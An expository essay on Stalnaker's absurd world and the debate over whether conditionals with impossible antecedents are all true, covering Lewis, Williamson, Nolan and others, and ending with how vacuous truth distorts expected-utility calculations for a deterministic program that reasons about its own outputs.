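# Stalnaker's absurd world and conditionals with impossible antecedents

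## How Stalnaker's theory makes every conditional with an impossible antecedent true

In *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker introduced the absurd world to handle conditionals, sentences of the form "if A, then B", in which A is impossible. The absurd world is a point in his models at which every sentence is true, including contradictions. When A is impossible, the theory evaluates B at that point, where B is true whatever B is, so the conditional is true. Most of the standard theories that followed have the same consequence, and many philosophers think it is wrong. The consequence also matters in decision theory, because a program that chooses by working out what would happen if its own algorithm returned a given output has to evaluate conditionals about outputs that the algorithm does not return and, being the algorithm it is, could not return.

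### Counterfactuals and possible worlds

A counterfactual is a conditional of the form "if A were so, B would be so", where A is the antecedent and B the consequent. David Lewis opened his book *Counterfactuals* (1973) with the example "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over", which Arregui's *Counterfactuals* (2025) still uses to introduce the subject. Lewis took this to mean roughly that kangaroos topple over in any state of affairs where they have no tails and which otherwise resembles ours as closely as their having no tails allows. Philosophers call a complete state of affairs a possible world. The actual world is one possible world, and the rest are ways things could have been. Despite the name, a counterfactual can have a true antecedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of someone observing that if Jones had taken arsenic,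 he would have just the symptoms he has now, which supports the view that he did take it.

A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose antecedent could not have been true. Timothy Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* begins with the example "If whales were fish, their behaviour would differ from what it actually is". Whales are mammals by nature, so presumably they could not have been fish. This impossibility does not depend on what anyone knows. We know that thinking has occurred, but the universe could have stayed lifeless forever, so "if thinking had never occurred, science would have flourished" is an ordinary counterfactual that happens to be false. Alexander Kocurek's *Counterpossibles* also excludes antecedents that break only the laws of physics, such as travel faster than light. Antecedents that conflict with mathematics count ("if Hobbes had squared the circle"),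 as do outright contradictions. Vacuism is the view that all counterpossibles are true. Non-vacuists hold that some are true and others false.

### From a test for belief to a rule for truth

Stalnaker starts from an ordinary conditional and does not set out to address impossibility. He imagines an opinion survey, taken during the Vietnam War, in which respondents mark this statement true or false: if China enters the war, the United States will use nuclear weapons. One way to answer is to read the statement as a material conditional, the truth-functional "if", which is true whenever its antecedent is false or its consequent is true. A respondent who is sure that China will stay out would then mark the statement true. Stalnaker rejects this reasoning because the falsity of the antecedent is "never sufficient reason to affirm a conditional". He also rejects the idea that a conditional affirms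 some connection between its two parts, because someone who expects American hawks to use the bomb whatever China does believes the statement but sees no connection.

Stalnaker adopts a suggestion by the philosopher F. P. Ramsey for deciding whether to believe a conditional "If A, then B". You add A hypothetically to your beliefs and then consider whether B is true. Ramsey's suggestion covers people with no opinion about A. Stalnaker extends it to people who think A is false by having them keep A and adjust their other beliefs only as far as consistency requires. This is still a test for belief, and the truth of a conditional should not depend on anyone's attitudes. He therefore replaces the adjusted beliefs with a possible world in which A is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one. The conditional is true just in case B is true in that world.

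An impossible antecedent defeats the recipe at the inserted step. No adjustment of one's other beliefs will make "it is raining and not raining" consistent, and no possible world makes it true. The formal theory needs a stipulation here. Its models, which Stalnaker adapts from Saul Kripke's work on the logic of possibility and necessity, are triples (K, R, λ):

- K is the set of worlds.
- R is the relation of relative possibility, or accessibility. "αRβ" means that β is possible relative to α, and every world is possible relative to itself.
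- λ is the absurd world, a member of K at which every sentence is true. It is isolated: no other world is possible relative to λ, and λ is possible relative to no other world.

To these he adds a selection function f, which takes an antecedent A and a world α and returns the world at which to check the consequent. With ">" for the conditional, the rule is that A > B is true at α if B is true at f(A, α), and false at α if B is false at f(A, α). Four conditions limit the choice of world, for all antecedents and every base world α:

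1. A is true at f(A, α).
2. f(A, α) = λ only if A is true at no world possible relative to α.
3. If A is true at α, then f(A, α) = α.
4. If B is true at f(B′, α) and B′ is true at f(B, α), then f(B, α) = f(B′, α).

Conditions (3) and (4) make the selections fit a single ranking of worlds by their resemblance to α, with α at the top. The right ranking depends on the context in which someone utters the conditional, and the logic does not specify it. Condition (2) prevents f from selecting λ when the antecedent could be true. Otherwise, "if A, then B and not B" would be true for some possible A, and a consistent assumption would lead to a contradiction.

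### The absurd world at work

An example with three worlds shows the effect. Let p be "the match is struck", r be "the match lights", and q be the contradiction "the match is struck and the match is not struck". Suppose α and β are possible relative to each other, and the sentences have the following truth values at each world.

| | α (actual) | β | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | false | true | true |
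| r | false | true | true |
| not r | true | false | true |
| q (p and not p) | false | false | true |

For the antecedent p, condition (1) leaves β and λ as candidates, and condition (2) excludes λ because β is possible relative to α and p is true there. So f(p, α) = β, which makes "if the match were struck, it would light" true at α and "if the match were struck, it would not light" false. For the antecedent q, condition (1) leaves only λ, so f(q, α) = λ. Every sentence is true at λ, so every conditional with the antecedent q is true at α, including "if q, r", "if q, not r" and "if q, the moon is made of cheese".

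Stalnaker remarks of the case where the antecedent A is impossible that "for this situation one needs an impossible world". His theory therefore included an impossible world from the start, but only one. Every sentence is true at that world, so a conditional with an impossible antecedent is true whatever its consequent.

Besides giving f a value in every case, λ lets Stalnaker define necessity in terms of the conditional. He defines □A, "necessarily A", as ¬A > A, where ¬ is negation. If A could be false, then f(¬A, α) is a possible world where ¬A is true and A is not, so ¬A > A is false. If A could not be false, then f(¬A, α) is λ, where everything is true, including A, so ¬A > A is true. The definition picks out the necessary truths because a conditional with an impossible antecedent is true even when its consequent contradicts its antecedent. He defines ◇A, "possibly A", as ¬(A > ¬A).

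With these definitions in hand he gives a proof system, C2. It has two rules of inference: from A and A ⊃ B infer B (⊃ is the material conditional), and from a theorem A infer □A. It has seven axiom schemes:

- (a1) every tautology
- (a2) □(A ⊃ B) ⊃ (□A ⊃ □B)
- (a3) □(A ⊃ B) ⊃ (A > B)
- (a4) ◇A ⊃ ((A > B) ⊃ ¬(A > ¬B))
- (a5) (A > (B ∨ C)) ⊃ ((A > B) ∨ (A > C))
- (a6) (A > B) ⊃ (A ⊃ B)
- (a7) ((A > B) & (B > A)) ⊃ ((A > C) ⊃ (B > C))

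By (a4), "if A, B" and "if A, not B" cannot both be true if A is possible (◇A). In ordinary talk we treat the two as opposites. In Stalnaker's example, a speaker denies that we would be out of Vietnam if Kennedy were alive by saying that we would still be in it if he were alive. Because (a4) requires ◇A, it does not preserve this opposition when the antecedent is impossible. This is somewhat ironic given Stalnaker's complaint about the survey, because on his theory an antecedent's falsity alone is never enough to make a conditional true, but its impossibility always is.

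### The missing "if"

As written, the 1968 text does not quite guarantee that every conditional with an impossible antecedent is true. Condition (2) lets f return λ *only if* A is impossible relative to α, but does not require f to return λ *if* A is impossible. Matthew Mandelkern's *The case of the missing 'If'* (2018) shows what this omission allows. If the three worlds of the table are each possible only relative to themselves, and f(p, α) is still β, all four conditions hold. Yet p is now impossible relative to α, and "if p, not p" is false at α because "not p" is false at β. The model therefore contains a false conditional with an impossible antecedent, which the theory was supposed to exclude. It also separates Stalnaker's definition of □ from the usual reading, on which □A is true when A is true at every accessible world. "Not p" is necessary at α on the usual reading, but not by Stalnaker's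 definition.

Mandelkern's repair is to read condition (2) as "if and only if". Together with the other conditions, this confines f to accessible worlds whenever an accessible world makes A true. Suppose instead that f(A, α) were an inaccessible world γ other than λ. Let B be a sentence true only at γ and λ. No accessible world makes B true, so by the repaired condition f(B, α) is λ. But A is true at λ and B is true at γ, so by condition (4) the two selected worlds are the same, which contradicts the assumption that γ is not λ. Stalnaker and Richmond Thomason had already fixed the problem in their formal companion paper, *A Semantic Analysis of Conditional Logic* (1970), by stipulating that any selected world other than λ must be accessible from the base world. Mandelkern recommends treating the 1970 version as the canonical one.

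The slip makes no difference when the antecedent is a contradiction. Every member of K except λ is a possible world, and a contradiction is true at no possible world, so condition (1) alone requires f to select λ. The same holds for any other antecedent that is true nowhere in K except at λ. The slip matters only when K contains worlds that are inaccessible from α.

### The same result without λ

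Lewis's 1973 theory also makes every conditional with an impossible antecedent true, but without an absurd world. Lewis lets several worlds tie for closest and requires the consequent to be true at all of them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates the theory, A > C is true if either no accessible world makes A true, or some accessible world where A and C are both true is closer than any where A is true and C is false. The first clause makes conditionals with impossible antecedents true, and it fits the ordinary logic of "all". Kocurek points out that if there are no zebras in my office, then all the zebras in my office are wearing pants. Similarly, if there are no worlds where A is true, then C is true at all the closest worlds where A is true.

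The empty set can replace the absurd world λ in Stalnaker's own theory too. *Incompleteness in Quantified Conditional Logic* (Kocurek, Walsh and Weiss 2026) restates the theory with a selection function that returns a set of at most one accessible world. If the antecedent is impossible, the set is empty, so any consequent is trivially true at every world in it. λ can then be dropped from the models as a technical convenience. Mandelkern's gap cannot arise either, because the selected worlds are accessible by definition. Objecting that no absurd world could exist is therefore not enough to refute the result that every conditional with an impossible antecedent is true.

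In a passage that Kocurek quotes, Lewis wrote that one may respond to an antecedent that is not really an entertainable supposition by saying with a shrug: "If that were so, anything you like would be ..." He also allowed an alternative, on which all counterpossibles are false. The choice makes little difference to expressive power, because each conditional can be defined from the other. If A ≫ C is the version that is false when A is impossible, then A ≫ C is equivalent to ◇A & (A > C), and A > C is equivalent to ◇A ⊃ (A ≫ C). Kocurek has found nobody who defends the all-false view, though Jonathan Lowe came close to it. Some antecedents are true at some worlds, but at none that the similarity ordering covers. Lewis notes in *Ordering Semantics* that one can extend the ordering to include the worlds left out, and a conditional with such an antecedent is then true only if its consequent holds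 at every world where the antecedent does. A conditional whose antecedent is true at no world remains vacuous.

### Williamson's argument that the result is no quirk

Williamson argues that vacuism follows from assumptions that hardly anyone would think to question in ordinary cases, which would make it more than an accident of the two related theories discussed so far. In what follows, |A| is the set of possible worlds where A is true, W is the set of all possible worlds, and ∅ is the empty set.

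1. The worlds where a conditional is true depend only on the worlds where its parts are true. For some function g, |A > B| = g(|A|, |B|).
2. What the consequent does at worlds where the antecedent is false is irrelevant, since the conditional concerns only what would hold if A did. So |A > B| = g(|A|, |A| ∩ |B|).
3. If A is impossible, |A| is empty, and so is its overlap with |B|. So |A > B| = g(∅, ∅), whatever B is.
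4. "If A, A" is true at every world: |A > A| = W.

By step 3, all counterpossibles are true at exactly the same worlds. By step 4, those of the form "if A, A" are true at all worlds. Hence g(∅, ∅) = W, and every counterpossible is a necessary truth. Without the second assumption, which is easy to overlook, the consequent could still affect whether the conditional is true when A is impossible. Step 4 rules out Lewis's alternative, on which all counterpossibles are false. A defender of that alternative cannot make an exception for "if A, A", because step 3 allows no exceptions.

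The argument is easier to follow without worlds. Williamson assumes that replacing the antecedent or consequent of a counterfactual with a necessarily equivalent one doesn't change its truth value, and that a conjunction counterfactually implies each of its conjuncts. By the second assumption, if whales were fish and behaved just as they actually do, they would behave just as they actually do. But "whales are fish and behave just as they actually do" and "whales are fish" are both impossible, so they are necessarily equivalent. By the first assumption, then, if whales were fish, they would behave just as they actually do. The same steps, starting from "whales are fish and behave differently", show that if whales were fish, they would behave differently.

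He also has a shorter argument. If A could not hold without B, then A would not hold without B; in symbols, □(A ⊃ B) ⊃ (A > B). An impossible A could not hold without B, because it could not hold at all, so A > B is true. The first premise is exactly Stalnaker's axiom (a3), so vacuism can be proved in C2 in a few lines. But this argument is a weaker reply to someone who doubts vacuism than the longer one. When A is impossible, □(A ⊃ B) holds automatically, so accepting (a3) for impossible antecedents is the same as accepting vacuism for them, and a doubter will want to restrict the axiom to possible antecedents. The premises of the longer argument are general claims about how a conditional's meaning depends on its parts, and they are harder to restrict without replacing the view of meaning behind them.

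Williamson notes that counterpossibles can be informative even if they are all true. Suppose someone is unsure whether Plato and Socrates were the same man, and a person he trusts tells him that if they had been, 2 + 2 would have been 5. He can work out that they were two men. Williamson also thinks the pressure towards vacuism can be resisted. The easiest assumption to reject is the first, that only possible worlds matter to the truth of a conditional. One can reject it by following Daniel Nolan, who admits many impossible worlds where Stalnaker had one.

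## Replacing the absurd world with many impossible worlds

Thomas Hobbes believed he could square the circle, that is, construct with ruler and compass a square of the same area as a given circle. Nobody could do this, as mathematicians later proved. Compare two sentences about his ambition:

- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children living in the South American mountains would have cared.
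- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, those children would not have cared.

The first sentence seems false and the second true, because the children would never have heard that Hobbes had squared the circle and had more serious worries. On vacuism, both sentences are true. The second comes from *Impossible Worlds* (Nolan 1997), which contrasts it with the claim that if Hobbes had squared the circle, everything would have been the case. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues 2017) put the pair in the form used here.

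### Nolan's repair

Nolan wants to allow false counterpossibles because we reason quite well about theories that could not be true. Set theorists disagree about the axiom of foundation, which rules out, among other things, sets that are members of themselves. If mathematical truths are necessary, one side is defending an impossibility. Yet someone who accepts the axiom can say that if it were false, there would be a non-well-founded set, and can deny that 1 would then equal 2. One could not draw this distinction with only the absurd world.

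Nolan therefore proposes that for every proposition that cannot be true, there is an impossible world where it is true. He imposes no logical rules on these worlds. A conjunction can be true at one of them when neither conjunct is, and a sentence can be both true and false there, or neither. The world where everything is true is still among them, but it is extremely unlike ours. A world that matches ours except that Hobbes secretly squared the circle is much closer.

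To turn closeness into a truth condition, Nolan adapts Lewis's system of spheres. Each possible world w has around it a family of nested sets of worlds, and the smaller the set, the more its members resemble w. A > B is true at w if and only if one of the following holds:

- No sphere around w contains a world where A is true.
- Some sphere around w contains a world where A is true, and B is true at every such world in that sphere.

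If the spheres include all worlds, as Nolan prefers, the first clause, the source of Lewis's vacuism, never applies, because every impossible A is true somewhere. In the Hobbes pair, the smallest sphere containing a world where he secretly squares the circle is one in which the children at all such worlds go on as they actually did, so "would not have cared" is true. Every larger sphere also contains these worlds, so no sphere makes "would have cared" true, and that conditional is false. The world where everything is true, at which the children both care and do not care, is too far out to affect either result.

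Adding impossible worlds doesn't change which arguments are valid. Nolan calls an argument valid if, in every model, its conclusion is true at every *possible* world where its premises are true, and "and", "or" and "not" behave classically at possible worlds. A contradiction therefore still entails every sentence, since no possible world makes it true. But the corresponding conditional no longer follows. Nolan imagines a far-off electron that both has and lacks negative charge. The existence of such an electron classically entails that all Australians vote for the Greens, but he thinks it false that they would if there were such an electron, since nobody would know about it.

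Other philosophers had proposed weakening logic so that it would also apply to impossible situations. Nolan thinks this cannot succeed, because we can also ask what would happen if the principles of the weaker logic failed. Logicians have even studied a system in which "A, therefore A" is invalid. A logic that held in every situation we can reason about would have hardly any principles.

### A relation for each antecedent

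Berto and colleagues give a simpler semantics, which doesn't use spheres. Their models contain a set of worlds, some possible and the rest impossible, and for each sentence A a relation R_A between worlds. Roughly, w R_A w′ means that w′ is just like w, other things being equal, except that A is true there. The truth value of a complex sentence depends on its parts in the usual way at possible worlds, but at impossible worlds the model assigns a truth value to every sentence directly, however complex. A > B is true at a possible world w if B is true at every w′ such that w R_A w′.

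They add two constraints. If w R_A w′, then A is true at w′, which guarantees that "if A, A" is always true. And if A is true at w, then w R_A w, which guarantees that A and A > B together entail B.

A model with two worlds is enough to make a counterpossible false. Let @ be a possible world and i an impossible one. Let A be "the match is struck and the match is not struck" and B be "the moon is made of cheese". Suppose that A is true and B is false at i, and that R_A leads from @ only to i. Then A > B is false at @, because B is false at i. If i were the absurd world, where every sentence is true, A > B would be true at @.

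Since i need not respect the meaning of "and", the model can also make "the match is struck" false at i, and then "if the match were struck and not struck, it would be struck" is false too. This is a drawback, but Kocurek gives an example where such a result might be welcome. Suppose that if every inference from a conjunction to its conjuncts had failed, both Priya and Quinn would be sad. To conclude that Priya would be sad, we would have to use the inference whose failure we are supposing.

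### Keeping impossible worlds at a distance

Impossible worlds could also disrupt ordinary counterfactuals. If I had no legs, I could not walk, but there are impossible worlds where I have no legs and walk anyway. Nolan's tentative remedy is the Strangeness of Impossibility condition: every possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible world is. In terms of R_A, if A is possible, R_A relates possible worlds only to possible worlds. Impossible worlds then do not affect counterfactuals with possible antecedents, and the standard logic applies to these unchanged. The condition also ensures that if A is possible and A > B is true, B is possible.

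Nolan is tempted by the Strangeness of Impossibility condition, but he doubts that we always respect it. He considers the claim that if experts came to prefer intuitionistic logic, which rejects the law of excluded middle, and it led to breakthroughs in many fields, it would turn out to be the correct logic after all. Someone who thinks classical logic is correct, but is not dogmatic about it, might accept this. The experts could behave in this way, so the antecedent is possible. The condition then restricts us to possible worlds, and classical logic is correct at all of them, so the claim must be false. Nolan concedes that the sentence may express a claim about evidence rather than a counterfactual of the relevant kind.

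Kocurek reports a case from David Vander Laan that is harder to dismiss. A student writes a program that searches for a proof of a contradiction in Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The claim that if the program printed "Contradiction!", Peano Arithmetic would be consistent sounds false. But the computer could malfunction, so the antecedent is possible. If the axioms are in fact consistent, they are consistent at every possible world, so Strangeness of Impossibility makes the claim true. We hear it as false because we hold fixed that the program is working properly, even though this takes us to a world where arithmetic is inconsistent. Berto and colleagues find Strangeness of Impossibility natural if R_A means "the same, other things being equal", but more contentious if it means closeness.

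### Closure and proofs by contradiction

If impossible worlds are allowed, counterfactuals are no longer closed under consequence, the rule that if B₁, ..., Bₙ together entail C, then A > B₁, ..., A > Bₙ together entail A > C. Nolan gives a counterexample. If only two things were the case, that there was a red rose and that there was a red apple, then there would be a red rose and there would be a red apple. But it would not be the case that some flower was the same colour as some fruit, because that would be a third thing.

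Williamson considers it a defect in a theory to give up elementary principles of this kind. Berto and colleagues answer that closure would commit them to the conclusions they are trying to avoid:

1. Classically, "p and not p" entails "q and not q".
2. By closure, if A > (p & ¬p) is true, so is A > (q & ¬q).
3. Let A be p & ¬p. Everything counterfactually implies itself, so (p & ¬p) > (p & ¬p) is true.
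4. Therefore (p & ¬p) > (q & ¬q) is true.

Any contradiction would then counterfactually imply every other. For example, if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be raining and not raining. To avoid this, one has to give up classical logic, closure, or the principle that everything counterfactually implies itself, and they give up closure. Williamson attributes essentially the same derivation to Lewis and treats it as an argument *for* vacuism, so the derivation does not settle which side is right, but it does show that the loss of closure is not specific to one model. The loss is also limited, because under Strangeness of Impossibility closure still holds whenever A is possible.

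Proofs by contradiction are a more serious difficulty. If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime, since no prime up to p divides it. It would also be composite, since it is larger than p. No number can be both, so there is no largest prime. Williamson observes that mathematicians are right to assert these counterpossibles, and asks how a non-vacuist can be right to assert them. If the laws of arithmetic may fail at the worlds where p is the largest prime, nothing guarantees that p! + 1 is prime there.

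Berto and colleagues reply that context determines what we hold fixed, as it does for possible antecedents. If Caesar had commanded in Korea, he would have used catapults if we hold his army fixed, or the atom bomb if we hold twentieth-century technology fixed. Similarly, we hold ordinary arithmetic fixed in the middle of a proof, but not when discussing whether there might be a largest number. They apply the same treatment to one of Williamson's own examples, in which someone answers "11" when asked for 5 + 7. It sounds false that he would have got the sum right if 5 + 7 were 13. Williamson argues that it is true because, if 5 + 7 were 13, 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more such steps 0 would be 1, so someone with 0 right answers would have 1. This reasoning holds fixed how sums change when we subtract 1 from each side, which the supposition gives us reason to doubt.

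Williamson objects that the conclusion that p! + 1 would be both prime and composite ought to move us to a context where arithmetic is no longer fixed, yet the proof remains compelling. He has a point, since non-vacuists have not said what would trigger the shift. Kocurek adds that vacuists must also explain how asserting the conditionals in such a proof conveys a particular step, which is unclear if they are true whatever their consequents.

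### Two names for Venus

Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus, and most philosophers hold that a true identity of this kind is necessary. Both sides accept "if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus", because it has the form "if A, A". Replacing "Hesperus" with "Phosphorus" in the consequent gives "if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus". Williamson accepts this too. Berto and colleagues reject it, because supposing that Hesperus and Phosphorus are two things gives no reason to think that either would be distinct from itself. In their models the two conditionals can differ in truth value, because one identity statement can be true at an impossible world where the other is not.

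Williamson thinks that counterfactuals concern things themselves, and that it makes no difference which name we use. For example, if a rocket would have hit Hesperus had it stayed on course, it would have hit Phosphorus. Berto and colleagues accept this conclusion but say the argument needs another premise, that the rocket could have stayed on course. Given Strangeness of Impossibility, we then need to consider only possible worlds, and Hesperus is Phosphorus in all of them. Williamson objects that it would be odd for the choice of name to matter only when the antecedent is impossible. Kocurek gives a more uniform answer, on which we can substitute one name for the other whenever the identity would still hold if the antecedent did. He also points out that a sentence's truth can depend on which name it contains even if the sentence isn't *about* names.

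Synonyms raise a harder version of the problem. "Furze" and "gorse" are two words for the same shrub. The conditional "If this were furze but not gorse, it would be furze but not gorse" is true. Replacing "gorse" with "furze" in the consequent gives "If this were furze but not gorse, it would be furze but not furze", which a non-vacuist will usually want to call false. Williamson concludes that if synonyms must contribute the same thing to the meaning of any sentence, then no two words could be synonyms on the impossible-worlds approach. A non-vacuist can accept this, but it is a considerable drawback.

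### Could the first Hobbes sentence only seem false?

Williamson grants that "the children would have cared" seems false. He explains this by a rule of thumb that anyone who accepts one of "if A, B" and "if A, not B" should reject the other. We imagine Hobbes at work in his room, see that the children would not have cared, and reject the opposite sentence without considering whether he could have succeeded. The rule is sensible because it never leads from a truth to an error when the antecedent is possible. Williamson cites psychological evidence that people do treat such pairs as inconsistent. He compares "every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs", which sounds false but is true under the standard logic of "every" because there are no dolphins in Oxford.

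Berto and colleagues look for cases where our judgements depart from the rule. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" and "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining" both seem true. With "it would be Tuesday" and "it would not be Tuesday" as consequents, they say, both conditionals seem false. The rule predicts neither pattern, because under it we would reject one of the first pair, and could reject one of the second pair only after accepting the other.

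Williamson himself had used contradictory antecedents to show that even non-vacuists must regard the rule as fallible. He holds that reflection can override the rule, as it does in proofs by contradiction. That deals with the first pair, though Kocurek remarks that if reflection can always override the rule, it is hard to say what would count against the account. The Tuesday pair is less secure than Berto and colleagues suggest, because if we keep everything else as it is, the day of the week should stay the same. On a Friday, then, "it would not be Tuesday" ought to be true by their own semantics.

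Nina Emery and Christopher Hill (2017) defend vacuism with a different explanation, based on Paul Grice's account of how speakers convey more than their words mean. "If you lose, you lose" is trivially true, so the hearer looks for a more useful message, perhaps that losing would not matter much. Emery and Hill think counterpossibles work similarly. Kocurek objects that messages of this kind usually disappear under negation. "It's not the case that if you lose, you lose" sounds terrible, whereas we can comfortably deny that if Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have ended world hunger. Williamson doesn't rely on this explanation either. He notes that adding "I don't mean to imply that those children were aware of Hobbes" hardly makes the first Hobbes sentence sound better. Stalnaker did not adopt Nolan's kind of repair in his later work. Kocurek lists Stalnaker's "Impossibilities" (1996),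 along with the 1968 theory, among vacuist works.

### Counterpossibles in science

If scientists depend on false counterpossibles, it is harder to dismiss the judgment that some counterpossibles are false as a careless habit of thought. In *Counterpossibles in Science*, McLoone, Grützner and Stuart tested how 86 biologists, half of whom had doctorates in biology, judge counterpossibles. They showed the biologists the logistic equation for population growth, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where N is the size of the population, r its growth rate and K the number of individuals the habitat can support. The equation treats N as continuous, so applied to rabbits it assumes that there can be fractions of a living rabbit. The biologists said whether they thought this was possible, then judged two conditionals about a rabbit population that satisfied the equation's assumptions.

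| What would eventually happen | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Its size would equal K | 51 | 25 |
| It would go extinct | 14 | 54 |

The second row leaves out 16 people who answered "I don't know". Nobody who judged either sentence true said it was true because its antecedent is impossible. They appealed to the mathematics, as did many who answered "false". Some who answered "false" wrote that the population approaches K without ever reaching it. McLoone and colleagues count this as a misunderstanding, but it is correct for any population that starts between 0 and K. The 25 "false" answers in the first row are therefore not evidence that biologists reason badly about the model.

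The experiment is weaker evidence about counterpossibles than it appears from these figures. Only 29 of the 69 reported answers were that fractional rabbits are metaphysically impossible, while 35 were that they are possible. Many participants therefore took themselves to be judging ordinary counterfactuals. McLoone and colleagues found no significant association between these answers and the judgements about extinction (p = .33), but a modest association could easily go undetected in a sample of this size.

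A vacuist can also accept the result. McLoone and colleagues argue that the biologists' verdicts rest on correct mathematics, and Williamson says his account does not call that mathematics into question. But the mathematics supports "the population would *not* go extinct", which vacuists also count as true. Inferring that "it would go extinct" is false takes a further step, which Williamson attributes to the rule of thumb.

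Dohrn, in *The Counterpossibles of Science Versus the Science of Counterpossibles*, argues that science can often manage without false counterpossibles, though he takes no side on vacuism. Peter Tan had claimed that we need a counterpossible to explain why diamond conducts electricity poorly: if diamond had not been covalently bonded, it would have been a better conductor. The antecedent is impossible because nothing without such bonds could be diamond. Dohrn replaces Tan's conditional with one about the matter that is actually diamond: if an intervention had undone its bonds, that matter would have conducted better and ceased to be diamond. The new antecedent is apparently possible, and the new conditional explains the poor conductivity just as well.

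Matthias Jenny's example from the theory of computation is harder to explain away. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop, and the validity problem is to determine whether a given formula of first-order logic is valid. No algorithm can solve either. Still, if an algorithm could decide validity, one could also decide halting. It seems false, however, that one could then decide every truth of arithmetic. Jenny argues that "A is reducible to B" means that problem A would be decidable if problem B were. Under vacuism, arithmetical truth would then be reducible to the validity problem, but it is not.

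Computer scientists have a precise definition that avoids the counterfactual. A is reducible to B if a machine with an "oracle" that supplies the answers to B could compute the answers to A. Jenny points out that Hartley Rogers, in a standard textbook, tests such definitions against an intuitive notion of reducibility, and that this notion is counterfactual. Dohrn replies that the intuitions only have to sort the cases correctly. We ask whether some procedure would turn answers to B into answers to A, and ignore whether B could be decidable at all. The conditionals that prompt the question need not have the truth values they seem to have. This reply leaves the mathematics intact, but a vacuist who gives it can't accept Jenny's counterfactual as a definition of reducibility, since on a vacuist reading it makes every problem reducible to every undecidable one.

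## What vacuous truth does to an agent that knows its own algorithm

A deterministic program that takes no input returns the same output every time it runs correctly, and that output follows mathematically from its code. Call the program A(). If A() returns Low, then "A() returns High" is false in the same way as "5 + 7 = 13", and no possible world makes it true. A conditional that begins "if A() returned High" is therefore a counterpossible, and more specifically a logical counterfactual, meaning that its antecedent contradicts a truth of logic or mathematics. Stalnaker's theory makes every such conditional true. This matters for decision theory because some decision theorists think that a good decision procedure must use these conditionals to choose.

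### Two copies of one program

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue for this with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each program knows that the other is identical and chooses once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. One player's payoffs are as follows.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
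|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what would happen if the agent performed them. Neither program's act affects the other's, so CDT varies the agent's own act and holds fixed the probability p that the other cooperates. The expected payoff is then 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p for cooperating and 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1 for defecting. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is.

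Soares and Fallenstein object that this calculation uses the payoffs 3 and 0, which two copies of one program can never receive. They want to vary what the *algorithm* returns, which changes both players' acts together. If the algorithm returned "cooperate", each copy would get 2, and if it returned "defect", each would get 1, so cooperating is better. Functional decision theory (FDT) rests on the same idea. But the algorithm returns only one of the two answers, so one of these conditionals has an impossible antecedent.

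Defenders of CDT reject the first step. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, holds that defecting is rational even if the players are certain to decide alike. The other player will defect or not regardless of what I do, so I do better by defecting than I would by cooperating. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, cooperating is a sign that one's twin will cooperate but does not cause the twin to do so.

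Lewis's conditionals also have possible antecedents. Even if the code returns "defect", a chip in one machine could misfire and make that machine cooperate, while the other machine runs the code correctly and defects. A causal theorist who asks only about physical acts therefore never needs the absurd world. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a longer version of the paper, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) agree that CDT gives the right advice to someone who can reprogram one copy after the copying, but they think it gives the wrong advice about code that both copies will run.

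The disagreement remains even if the copies are imperfect. Suppose the other player matches the agent's choice 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. Then cooperating yields an expected 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Cooperating is better whenever the match rate is above 75%, but on the causal calculation defecting is still better by 1.

### High, Med and Low

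CDT's best-known formula comes from Stalnaker himself. In a letter of 1972, published as *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker 1980), he proposed to calculate the expected utility of an act a as

U(a) = Σ P(a > o) u(o)

where o ranges over mutually exclusive outcomes that cover all the possibilities, u(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(a > o) is the probability of the conditional "if I did a, o would result". He preferred this to the ordinary conditional probability of o given a because an act can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to bring it about. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in 1978 and distinguished the causal theory from the evidential one, which uses conditional probabilities.

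Stalnaker also remarked that the probabilities P(a > o) form a probability distribution, "excepting the absurd case". Normally the selection function picks a possible world and exactly one outcome occurs there, so the weights in the formula sum to 1, but at the absurd world λ every outcome occurs.

Suppose the actions High, Med and Low yield utilities of 3, 2 and 1, and an agent is certain that its code returns Low. Let a in the formula be the claim that the code returns a given action. The antecedents for High and Med are then impossible, so every conditional with either antecedent is true and has probability 1.

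| Action | P(a > 3) | P(a > 2) | P(a > 1) | U(a) | U(a) with 4 subtracted from every utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | −6 |
| Med | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | −6 |
| Low | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

The ranking is meaningless because it depends on the zero point of the utility scale, which is arbitrary. With the original utilities, High and Med tie for first with a score of 6, although neither could yield more than 3. If we subtract 4 from every utility, Low comes first. Low's weights sum to 1, so its score falls by 4, while the weights of High and Med each sum to 3, so their scores fall by 12. Subtracting anything more than 2.5 is enough to put Low first. We can also raise the scores by describing the outcomes more finely. If we divide the outcome worth 3 into "3 and it rains" and "3 and it doesn't rain", High and Med go from 6 to 9.

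The agent doesn't have to be certain of its output for this to happen. Suppose it gives probability 0.9 to its code returning Low and 0.1 to its returning High. High scores 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 3 = 5.7, and Low scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5. Med still scores 6, so the formula gives its highest score to the one action the agent is sure its code does not return.

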